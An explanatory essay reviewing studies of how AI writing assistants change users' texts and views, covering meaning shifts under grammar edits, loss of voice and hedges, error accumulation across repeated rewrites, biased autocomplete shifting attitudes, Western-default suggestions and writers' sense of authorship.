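The distance depended heavily on the instruction. With the embedding model MiniLM and no expert comments, the "minimal" instruction moved the essays by 0.347 for Gemini and 0.240 for GPT-5 mini, while the grammar instruction moved them by only 0.039 and 0.051. The wording of the request also mattered a good deal in Karpo and Chernodub's tests on learners' sentences.

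Abdulhai and colleagues emphasise that models altered the meaning even when given expert feedback and told to correct only grammar. But the feedback seems to explain much of this effect. By a Google embedding model's measure, the grammar instruction alone shifted the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 for all three models. Adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the shift, to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Many of those comments asked for better claims, evidence or reasoning, which conflicted with the instruction to correct only grammar. People who ask a chatbot to check an email's grammar rarely attach an expert's critique of the argument.

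A model can make a serious error even when its edits change little on average. One student argued that phasing in self-driving cars would cause "lingering tension" and that, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for them. Neither sentence contained a grammatical mistake, but when Claude 3.5 Haiku edited the passage for grammar, it changed the clause to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's reasoning.

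The student's clause means that the drawbacks are at least as great as the benefits, which is a reason to wait. Haiku's clause reverses the comparison, which makes it a reason to go ahead. But the new sentence still uses the clause, introduced by "since", as the reason for concluding that America is not ready. The model may have replaced the informal "perks" and "cons" with more formal words and put them in the wrong order.

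The edit changed the student's position in other ways too. It dropped "perhaps", which made a tentative conclusion definite. It added that the country would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently", although the student had not said that better implementation would be enough. It also added a claim that the tension would last until production costs fell, although the student's two sentences do not mention production costs.

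This example shows that a request for grammar corrections can reverse an argument, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed students' conclusions and that the edited essays drifted towards support for self-driving cars. For the 86 essays, they support this with selected examples but don't count how many essays changed sides.

The human baseline is also limited because the students were revising their own work and knew what they had meant. A professional editor would make a fairer comparison with a writing assistant, since both have to infer what the author meant. The students' revisions may have been small partly because some of them did not try very hard. Another limitation is that all three models were small versions that companies offer for speed and low cost.

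### What happens to the writer's voice

A writer's voice is the set of habits in wording and self-reference by which readers recognise that writer. Personal stories are a better test of voice than newspaper arguments. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) used 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from oral histories, written recollections and posts on Reddit and Facebook. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, leading models at the time of the study in March 2026, rewrote each story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites.

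Van Nuenen used three prompts: one to improve the story "while preserving its meaning", one to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and one only to rewrite it. Van Nuenen then measured 13 markers of style that researchers use to describe or identify writers, such as sentence length, contractions, commas and variety of vocabulary.

When the prompt asked for improvement, all three models moved each of the 13 markers in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. Commas rose from about 8 to 13 per story, and the share of stories with at least one dash went from 26% to 72%. The rewrites also used longer and more varied words. Five of the markers measure vocabulary and would tend to move together, which makes the agreement on all 13 a little less striking, but the three models come from competing companies.

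Asking the models to preserve the author's voice only partly reduced the changes. To compare markers with different units, Van Nuenen divided the average change in each by its standard deviation to get an effect size, which by convention is large at 0.8. The average effect size was 1.11 when the models were asked to improve the story, 1.16 when they were asked only to rewrite it, and 0.76 when they were asked to keep the voice, 32% lower than when they were asked to improve it. With the request to keep the voice, two markers reversed direction for GPT-5.4 and Claude, which used slightly more contractions than the original writers.

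The voice instruction reduced the models' increases in emotional words and word length by a little over half, but it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and of function words, such as "the" and "of", by only 10% to 15%. It is therefore probably easier for a user to stop a model from embellishing a story than from making it less personal.

The voice instruction sometimes made things worse. One writer messaged a stranger on a chat server who had changed their name to "disgusting trash", and felt "the purest form of happiness" at having cheered them up. Claude's version, written under this instruction, says that the narrator felt "Not proud, not accomplished", only quietly happy. The original does not say whether the writer felt proud, so the model made up a first-person claim about the writer's feelings.

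Van Nuenen also found that the rewritten stories used words such as "because" less often, and abstract nouns and phrases such as "looking back" more often. On average, their narrators describe fewer events as they happen and sound as if they have already understood them. Under the voice instruction, the models no longer cut back on describing events, but they still removed explicit reasons and added hindsight.

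Van Nuenen also tested whether a rewrite kept enough of the original style to be matched to its source. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, identifies authors by patterns they seldom control, such as how often they use certain short strings of letters. Van Nuenen compared each rewrite with all 300 originals on measures of this kind and checked whether the closest one was its source. The closest original was the source for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. A method based on the most frequent words gave similar results of 15.7% for GPT-5.4, 2.3% for Claude and 0.3% for Gemini.

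These figures cover only style, and a reader could presumably match most of the rewrites by plot. The study also doesn't compare the models with human editors, whose rewrites might be hard to match too. Because it includes only one text per story, it doesn't show whether a longer sample of someone's AI-edited writing would still identify them.

### Why the same kind of score supports opposite conclusions

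Van Nuenen also compared the originals and rewrites with MiniLM, one of the embedding models that Abdulhai and colleagues used. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers. The similarity score for two texts, usually based on the angle between their lists, reflects how close they are in topic and wording. Identical texts score 1. On average, GPT-5.4's rewrites scored 0.90 against their originals, Claude's 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84, while random pairs of stories scored 0.22. Van Nuenen concluded that the models had mainly changed the form of the stories, not their content. Abdulhai and colleagues, however, treat shifts in the same kind of embedding as changes in meaning.

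The two sets of results are compatible, because whether a similarity of 0.85 counts as high depends on what the rewrites are compared with. Van Nuenen compared them with unrelated stories, and almost any retelling of the same events would look faithful next to those. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' revisions with the writers' own light edits, so even a faithful rewrite could look like a distortion if it was thorough.

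Neither comparison settles whether the meaning changed, because an embedding mixes topic, wording, tone and the position a text takes. A formal paraphrase can noticeably change a text's embedding without committing its author to anything new, while a single word can reverse a claim and hardly change the embedding. The Claude story that denies the narrator felt proud is still about the same chat server, stranger and happiness, so most of what an embedding captures is unchanged.

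Two other papers show how much such scores can miss. For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients and quantities, so it heavily penalises a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter but ignores a change from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms. General-purpose measures, including a model acting as judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these specialised scores. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found that a news article still had a similarity of about 0.78 to its original after losing about two-thirds of the facts they tracked.

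The plots that accompany such scores need similar caution. Abdulhai and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce embeddings with hundreds of dimensions to the two that a page can show. This method finds the direction in which the points differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and discards the rest. When van Nuenen plotted the stories in this way, using measures of style instead of embeddings, the two axes captured 35% and 25% of the variation, so the plot left out 40%.

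The method also tends to emphasise what the models have in common. If a model moves every essay the same way, that shared movement is likely to fall along one of the two axes and dominate the picture, even if the essays differ in many other respects. The axes are also unlabelled, so movement to the right could mean more support for self-driving cars, fewer pronouns or longer words. The models moved the essays into a region that contained none of the originals, but those were written by only 86 students on one topic, and a professional columnist's essay might lie there.

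The plots are good evidence that the models revised the essays differently than their authors did, and that different models made similar changes. Finding out whether the arguments changed requires reading the essays or testing for particular changes in meaning.

### Changes in the strength of a claim

Words that show how strongly a writer means something are usually short and easy to lose. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) gives the example of a passage about a mineral that holds "roughly" 1.5 percent water by weight. If an editor changes "roughly" to "exactly", the claim becomes more precise without any new measurement. A true value of 1.49 percent would fit the original but make the edited version false.

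Kaliutau tested whether models notice such changes when they check a rewrite. The test planted one change, such as "often" to "always" or "some streams" to "all streams", in each of 80 passages written by language models. In one condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, a model reworded all the other sentences but kept the altered one word for word. Four models then judged whether each altered passage preserved the meaning of the original. In a third condition, the judges saw the same rewrites but also had a checklist of changes to look for, including changes in certainty, frequency and scope.

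The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved an altered passage.

| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

The judges rejected every passage that openly denied the original, but they sometimes noticed a subtler change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek approved a passage that changed "often" to "always" in "we often mistake familiarity for understanding", calling the shift "minor". It rejected the same passage when given the checklist. People who receive a fully revised draft from a chatbot face the same difficulty in judging whether the changes alter their meaning.

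The checklist result is encouraging, since a user could easily add similar instructions. However, Kaliutau did not test how often the checklist makes judges reject faithful full paraphrases. The judges were also fairly small models, and one person chose which changes to plant.

Because Kaliutau planted the errors, these figures do not show how often models make them unprompted. A smaller check in the same paper gives a better indication. The model that did the rewording was told to keep every factual statement and qualification, but in a review of 24 of its rewrites, 20 appeared to contain some further change in what the passage claimed. One rewrite presented an inference about the structure of the universe as a certainty. Only one reviewer made these judgements, and some of the changes may be trivial, but the rate is high given those instructions.

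Kaliutau, Nnamdi and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of error in ordinary rewriting, showing in *Epistemic Erosion* that models' summaries and rewrites can change how certain a clinical, legal or scientific text sounds. These changes can spread when other people rely on the rewritten text. The paper cites a 2014 study of news about correlational health research, in which 81% of stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release did, compared with 18% when it did not. People introduced the exaggeration in that study, so a model that strengthens a claim adds to an existing problem.

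A model can also weaken a claim. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) therefore proposes a measure that records increases and decreases in certainty separately. The measure is applied to single sentences, where models are less likely to add unrelated material that would distort the comparison. But it uses another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to rate how certain each version is, so its accuracy depends on the accuracy of those ratings.

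When people check rewrites themselves, they find that most preserve the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), four researchers compared 282 altered scientific claims with the originals and judged 81.8% of them consistent. All the prompts told the model to preserve the meaning. The model had rewritten some claims to please reviewers or to sound more cautious, and had inserted a single word in others. The share judged consistent ranged from 74.5% for claims meant to please reviewers to 90.0% for those with one decorative word added.

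This test is probably harsher than ordinary proofreading, because asking for a more cautious tone invites the model to change the claim's strength. One rewrite changed "46.6% of participants" to "approximately 46.6%". But each text was a single claim, and a longer text has more places for errors.

The four researchers often disagreed about which claims had changed. Their agreement was only 0.25 on kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the labels are the same, and a statistic less sensitive to this gave 0.71. Wu and colleagues conclude that readers agree that changes of meaning are uncommon but disagree about which rewrites changed the meaning. An automatic judge cannot settle the cases on which careful readers disagree.

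In *PEERREVEAL*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) provide larger-scale evidence that faithful rewriting is possible. To test a program for detecting AI-written peer reviews, they assembled 1,810 reviews of papers in machine learning, the natural sciences, or psychology and social science that a model had rewritten from human reviews. The model worked from notes on each review's contents, without seeing the review itself, and had to keep the reviewer's reasons, judgement and stance while changing the organisation and emphasis. This is close to what an assistant does when it expands someone's notes into a full text.

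Li and colleagues kept only production methods that met a minimum standard of faithfulness to the original reviews. Their collection shows that models can expand notes into a full review without changing the verdict, but because of the screening it cannot show how often they fail. A model did the screening, and it may be good at telling whether a reviewer still recommends rejection and gives the same reasons. Kaliutau's results suggest that it would be less reliable at noticing that "may be a problem" has become "is a problem", especially when all the surrounding sentences are new.

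### Rewriting a text more than once

Many texts pass through a model more than once. A writer might ask for a shorter version, then a friendlier one, then one with the budget paragraph moved to the top. Errors in one version can carry over into the next.

Laban and colleagues at Microsoft built a benchmark called DELEGATE-52 to measure this accumulation. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, fiction, subtitles and computer code. It is hard to know what the correct result of an edit looks like, so they used tasks that can be undone. In one, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. A fresh session of the same model then merges those files back into one, in date order. If the model has made no mistakes, the result matches the original. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, and measured how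 much of the document had survived.

After one round trip, the best models had preserved nearly everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8%, GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2%. After ten, their scores had fallen to 80.9%, 71.5% and 73.1%, an average loss of about 25%. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half.

Most round trips did little or no damage, but a few did a great deal. If GPT-5.4 had lost the same proportion in every round trip as in the first, it would have ended at about 56%, well below its actual score. Drops of ten points or more in a single round trip accounted for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's contained at least one such drop. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice.

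A user who finds the first few edits sound therefore has limited reason to trust the later ones. The risk also grows with document length. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which are already longer than an ordinary email, but only 59.9% of those ten times as long.

DELEGATE-52 cannot test polishing, because no instruction can turn a polished text back into the exact wording of its draft. Its tasks are difficult reorganisations of documents, and models did worse on those than on small local changes. A message that somebody polishes ten times may lose less content than these documents did, but it may lose more of its writer's voice, which the benchmark does not measure. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and says that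 commercial products can reduce such errors with checking steps and specialised software. However, when the researchers gave four models basic tools for editing files and running code, scores fell by about six points on average.

Ghafouri and Ferrara studied a different kind of repetition, in which one model passes information to another. They gave Gemini 3 Flash a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received that message with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times.

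Of the 26 details Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every run, but quotations, percentages and hedges, such as a councillor's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", disappeared early. The researchers estimate that half of the hedges were gone after a single step, though the article contained only two. By the end, the text was about 50 words long. When they asked the model to present the information to a human reader, it did not recover the missing details, as the data processing inequality predicts.

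Another experiment started with ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to completely certain. They initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, the models had brought all of them close to 4.4. Models may therefore tend to move claims towards a moderate level of confidence, which would strengthen some writers' claims and weaken others'.

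These chains resemble a situation that may become common, in which Dana asks one model to expand a short note into an email and Sam asks another to summarise it. Each model works only from the text it receives and can't ask Dana what she meant. Dana and Sam's exchange has two steps, though, not 100, and some of the loss in the chains came from the instruction to share "the important parts", which is practically a request to leave things out. But hedges were among the first details to go, and a model summarising Dana's email has to judge whether "not sure about the budget yet" is important. Human readers in the same study rated the retold texts as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

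OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the researchers ran these tests, and some of the errors are probably becoming rarer. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-4o, from November 2024, preserved 14.7% of a document after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, preserved 71.5%. Changes in style may not become rarer in the same way. Corrupting a set of accounts is plainly a failure that developers can train models to avoid, but many users would regard longer words, fewer contractions and smoother sentences as the improvement they had asked for.

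## Experiments with writers

The writers of the student essays and personal stories were not present to object to the models' rewrites. In other studies, people write with an assistant and can accept, edit or ignore its suggestions, usually alongside a comparison group that writes unaided. If the assistant is assigned at random, the two groups should on average be alike in everything else, so a difference between their texts probably comes from the assistant.

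### An essay on money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues took the five instructions they gave their models from their own trial, in which 100 people each wrote an essay answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They recruited native English speakers living in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and offered them $8 for about 35 minutes' work. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI or the internet. The other 55 could use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini however they liked in a chat window.

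Twelve of the 55 participants refused to let the model generate any of the essay. The researchers classed 28 participants as light users, because they reported that the model had produced less than 40% of their text and their chat logs supported this. The other 27 were classed as heavy users.

Heavy users wrote neutral essays, which neither agreed nor disagreed that money leads to happiness, 68.9% more often than the control group. This increase is relative, so if 40 of every 100 control essays were neutral, for example, about 68 of every 100 heavy users' essays would be. The model GPT-4o judged which side each essay took. Abdulhai and colleagues give two figures for how often chance alone would produce such a gap, 1.7% in one place and under 3.6% in another. Both are below the conventional limit of 5%, but not by much.

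The heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than the control group rated theirs. Yet the heavy users were as satisfied with the result as people who had written every word, and they reported as much difficulty organising their thoughts. A company that measured only customer satisfaction would not detect the loss of voice.

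The experiment randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, so the comparison between heavy users and the control group is not randomised. People with no firm view on money and happiness may be more likely both to let the chatbot write the essay and to end up taking a neutral position. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that suggests a difference of this kind among students. Those who enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to AI output, while those who struggled with it were more likely to use the text unchanged.

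The randomised comparison would compare all 55 people with access to all 45 without it. Light users' essays and ratings resembled the control group's, so including them would shrink the effect. Suppose again that 40% of the control group's essays were neutral, and that light users matched them. Then about 54% of the essays from everyone with access would be neutral. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of 14 points or more about one time in six. A trial would need around 400 people to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size.

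It is also unclear whether the neutral essays misrepresented anybody. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the essays failed to convey what the writers thought, but the opening questionnaire asked about AI and writing habits, not about money. "It depends" is a reasonable answer to the essay question, and some heavy users may have believed it. The ratings of voice are better evidence, since the writers are the best judges of whether a text sounds like them.

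### Autocomplete with an opinion

Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling what the assistant suggests and comparing everyone who had it with everyone who did not. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and the rest had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set to argue either for or against social media. The tool ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Another 500 people judged what opinions the posts expressed.

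In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), participants who used a biased AI writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they held the same opinion. The survey result is more surprising, because anyone who accepts biased suggestions will have some biased text in their writing.

Much of the same team ran two follow-up experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, led the work. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

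*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some participants wrote unaided. Others had a tool running GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group had no tool but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey, which included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

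People who had used the tool were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. An average shift of half a point equals half the people moving one step, say from "not sure" to a mild yes. The tool also shifted people's views more than the list did, which suggests that the effect doesn't come only from learning new arguments. But the two groups' exposure wasn't equal, since people read the list once at the start, while the tool's suggestions kept appearing.

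About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. This comparison is weaker than the main one because these people selected themselves. But people who disagreed with the tool were presumably the most likely to refuse its text, which should have made this group less favourable to testing than the control group. Selection therefore can't easily explain the shift.

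Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions. Each then wrote about the death penalty, votes for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who typed "In my view". The tool, now running GPT-4, continued with the argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the tool's position, while the control group's did not change.

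Warning some participants about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it straight afterwards. About three-quarters of those who had the tool called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that it had influenced them.

Warnings about AI do work in some other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* had 2,144 Americans discuss economic policy with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change their minds. ChatGPT persuaded them less when they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. The experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* had people classify tissue samples with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Those who had read a warning picked up less of the AI's bias.

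One plausible explanation is that people can tell that a chatbot making a case is arguing against them, and they can check a recommendation about a tissue sample against the sample itself. An autocomplete phrase appears as a possible end to the writer's own sentence, so the writer may not see it as a claim to resist. The warnings also differed, and telling people that a tool sides with their political rivals gives them a stronger reason for suspicion than telling them that it is biased. Nobody seems to have tested the same warning across all these settings.

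The researchers did not design the experiments to find out why attitudes changed. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their stated opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. The last explanation best fits the people who accepted none of the suggested text.

Naaman points out that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could decide an American election. But the survey came right after the writing, so the shift may fade within days. The researchers also biased the tools on purpose, which no company is known to have done with an email program, so the results show how far a biased autocomplete tool could change people's opinions.

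### From suggestion to sentence

Bhat and colleagues interviewed people who were watching replays of their own writing sessions. They propose an explanation of how a suggestion can influence someone who feels in full control, a process they call "reactive writing" and divide into three steps.

Suggestions take the writer's attention. A participant with professional training described pausing to compose the next thought when a sentence appeared: "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The participant began typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

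The writer then decides whether to accept the text, usually by asking whether they agree with it, which is a much easier test to pass than whether it is what they wanted to say. One person had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Others admired the prose and took its polish as a sign of expertise. One writer read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then began pressing Tab before finishing the sentence.

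Finally, the writer makes the text personal by trimming it, changing words or adding an example from their own life. The main idea usually stays. One participant accepted the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall" because they were unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. Bhat and colleagues interpret this as a move to a more qualified position. But someone who reads only the finished sentence sees "social media is good for society", which is arguably a stronger claim than the one the writer doubted.

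Rejecting a suggestion did not remove its influence. A participant who disliked the tool's positive suggestions about social media wrote counterarguments to them, so the suggestions still determined the topic. The writers felt in control because they could refuse or undo anything, but they could not choose which ideas the tool suggested or know what they would have thought of without them.

The interviews involved only 19 people, who had to explain their thoughts afterwards. To see whether the pattern held more widely, Bhat and colleagues used 1,291 logged sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. The logs therefore help to explain that experiment's result but do not independently confirm it.

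The researchers sorted both the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions from the tool critical of social media, and 14.5% of the text that its users submitted. Across all topics and both versions of the tool, a topic's frequency in the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the final text, and 51% of the variation in its share of the words that people typed themselves.

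Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic also roughly quadrupled the odds that a person would write about it. If 20% of people would otherwise have mentioned loneliness, that would raise the share to about 50%. When the researchers counted only words the writers typed themselves, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65, which would raise the share to 29%.

These last figures probably overstate the tool's influence, because it based its suggestions on what the person had already written. Someone who began by writing about loneliness would have seen more suggestions about loneliness. The difference between the groups is more reliable evidence, because writers did not choose whether their tool praised or criticised social media.

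The logs also show that people with the tool finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269, although on average about 31% of an assisted essay came from the tool. They had suggestions on the screen for about 110 seconds, compared with 72 seconds in a simulation of when suggestions would have appeared to people writing unaided. Much of the time they saved on typing seems to have gone into reading and judging suggestions.

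GPT-3 is several generations old. Bhat and colleagues expect more neutral tools to interrupt writers too, and writers to keep accepting suggestions that are good enough, but they are less sure about persuasion. A better model could help by matching writers' views more often, but it could also make them less wary, because the writers who became less wary were those whose early suggestions had fitted well.

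### Indian and American writers

An assistant can favour one way of writing even if nobody set it to. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Each wrote four short texts in English: three about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

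The researchers gave the model no cultural instructions. They had found that it defaulted to Western suggestions with or without "Give American suggestions" in its prompt. It switched to Indian ones once the text before the cursor provided an Indian context. The most common suggestions included "is pizza because" and "is sushi because" for the food task, and "is christmas because" for the festival task. A writer who had already typed "My favourite festival is Diwali" would be much less exposed to Western suggestions than one who paused after "is".

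Agarwal and colleagues found that when Indian participants wrote with AI suggestions, their writing moved closer to the Americans', both in what they wrote about and in how they described it. Indian participants took about 53% of their final text from the suggestions, and Americans 42%. Some Indian participants wrote about their own food and festivals as though explaining them to a Western outsider. Part of this evidence is embedding similarity, which cannot separate topic from style. But the researchers also coded the essays by hand for cultural references, and a change in the favourite food someone names is easier to interpret than a change in a similarity score.

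The researchers' claim that AI helped Americans more is weaker. Suggestions cut the time per text by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Americans benefited more only when the researchers divided writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, and only among texts with seven or fewer.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indian participants had to modify suggestions more often, in 63.5% of texts against 59.4%. To test the difference, they drew 100 random samples from the same texts and treated each sample as a separate observation, which makes almost any gap look statistically significant. Within each group, the results varied by more than four points from sample to sample, so the four-point gap could easily be chance.

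The Indian participants may also have been closer to American culture than most Indians are, since Prolific is mainly a Western site that runs in English. If so, the experiment probably understates how much the suggestions would change other Indians' writing. The Indian and American participants did still differ on eight of ten values in a questionnaire, such as tradition and conformity.

### Longer emails that resemble one another

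Emails suit these experiments because the researcher can decide in advance what the sender needs to say. In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people nine emails to answer on their phones. Each email came with a briefing that contained facts for the reply, such as the date when the participant could not attend a school reunion. The model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, did not see the briefings. A real assistant is in the same position when the sender knows something that isn't in the conversation.

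Each participant answered three emails with each of three interfaces. One had no AI. Another generated a full reply from an optional prompt, like the reply buttons in current email apps. The third, which the researchers designed, suggested answers to individual sentences in the incoming email, and could then polish the result or draft a whole reply. The table shows the averages.

| | No AI | Sentence suggestions | Full reply |
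|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per reply | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Keystrokes | 322 | 175 | 147 |
| Length in characters | 303 | 483 | 536 |
| Similarity between different people's replies | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Replies missing a key point of the briefing | 13% | 23% | 18% |

With full generation, people typed less than half as much and sent replies 77% longer. The similarity scores compare replies by different people to the same email using the same interface. The unaided replies were fairly similar because they answered the same message, but the AI-assisted ones were more alike. Both AI interfaces roughly halved the rate of spelling and grammar errors.

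How people used the AI mattered more than which interface they had. In 83 cases a participant had the model write the whole reply without giving it any input, and 49% of those replies missed a key point of the briefing. These cases illustrate the prompt argument, because the model had no information about the sender's plans and could only guess.

Zindulka and colleagues read all the emails and thought most of the ones that departed from the briefing would still have been believable. For example, someone who receives a warm, well-organised acceptance of an invitation has no reason to suspect that the sender is busy that day.

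Participants could have caught these mistakes, but those using full generation sent 78% of their replies without editing the draft. Participants rated both AI interfaces as faster and more helpful than writing unaided, and as producing better replies, but felt somewhat less in control of the content. Only five of the 126 preferred to have no AI. Many were evidently willing to give up a little control to cut their typing time by at least a third.

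### Whose text does it feel like?

In two experiments, with 30 and 96 people, Draxler and colleagues found that participants did not feel they owned AI-generated text but put their own names to it without crediting the AI. Their 2023 paper, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, is named after this pattern. Personalising the text to the user did not change the pattern.

That last finding contrasts with the experiment in which the public gave Robin, a fictional blogger, almost full credit when the model had been trained on the blogger's earlier writing. People may judge other people's authorship by where a text's style came from, but their own by what they remember doing.

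The more influence participants had over a text, the more they felt they owned it. They were more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI one, but they gave similar reasons in both cases for signing the text themselves. This makes it less likely that people leave the AI uncredited only because they are embarrassed about using a machine. They may also be following an old convention that whoever commissions a text may sign it.

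A writer's "influence" could mean the share of words they typed, the length of their prompt, or the number of decisions they made. In *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, Arnold and Kim (2025) propose a measure based on decisions, called the amplification ratio. It divides the information in the system's output by the information in the user's input, both of which can be counted in bits, as with Dana's prompt. The ratio is high when a user asks for a whole essay in one line, and also when they click "Accept" on a grammar correction, because a single yes-or-no choice supplies at most one bit.

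They suggest that tools with a low ratio would leave writers more in control. In one of their prototypes, the user asks for a revision but has to type it, while the model offers three possible next phrases at each point. Each choice among three options supplies up to 1.6 bits, so twenty choices supply up to 32. In their invented example, a Wikipedia editor describing a book notices that the model keeps offering words like "revolutionary" and "groundbreaking". She stops to ask what is interesting about the book and types "a structured" instead.

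Arnold and Kim have tried these designs only informally. They acknowledge that a user could tap through the suggestions without thinking and so supply hardly any information, however many taps it took. The ratio is also a limited measure of ownership, because someone who accepts a grammar correction surely still feels that the email is theirs, even though the ratio is high.

The other experiments support the idea that people feel writing is more their own when they do more of it. In the trial on money and happiness, light users of AI rated their essays' voice about as highly as people who had no AI, and heavy users rated it much lower. Zindulka and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Fu and colleagues in which people who received whole suggested emails acted mainly as editors and finished faster. Those who received one sentence at a time kept a greater sense of agency and wrote more original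 content.

Writers' sense that they own a text is poor evidence that its ideas are theirs. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed had added their own examples and phrasing and felt in charge of the text, even when its direction had come from the tool. Heavy chatbot users notice that the essay does not sound like them, but someone who writes most of the words around a few suggestions may not notice the tool's influence.

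Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea is his. Bhat and colleagues similarly advise software designers to hold back suggestions at the cursor until the writer's direction is clear, and to put anything that might change the argument off to the side. Both proposals fit the interviews, but no experiment has yet tested either by comparing writers' opinions before and after.

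### What short paid tasks leave out

Nearly all these participants were strangers paid a small fee to write on an assigned subject. Agarwal and colleagues paid $2 for four texts and a questionnaire. Someone paid at that rate has a reason to finish quickly, and doesn't have to worry about how the text turns out because nobody will reply to it.

Zindulka and colleagues found signs of this in a pilot study. Participants typed nothing to guide nearly 80% of the suggestions they used, and in 30% of emails they combined suggestions and made no changes afterwards. The researchers therefore included briefings in the main experiment, but they think it may still exaggerate people's willingness to accept unsuitable text, since a bad reply had no consequences.

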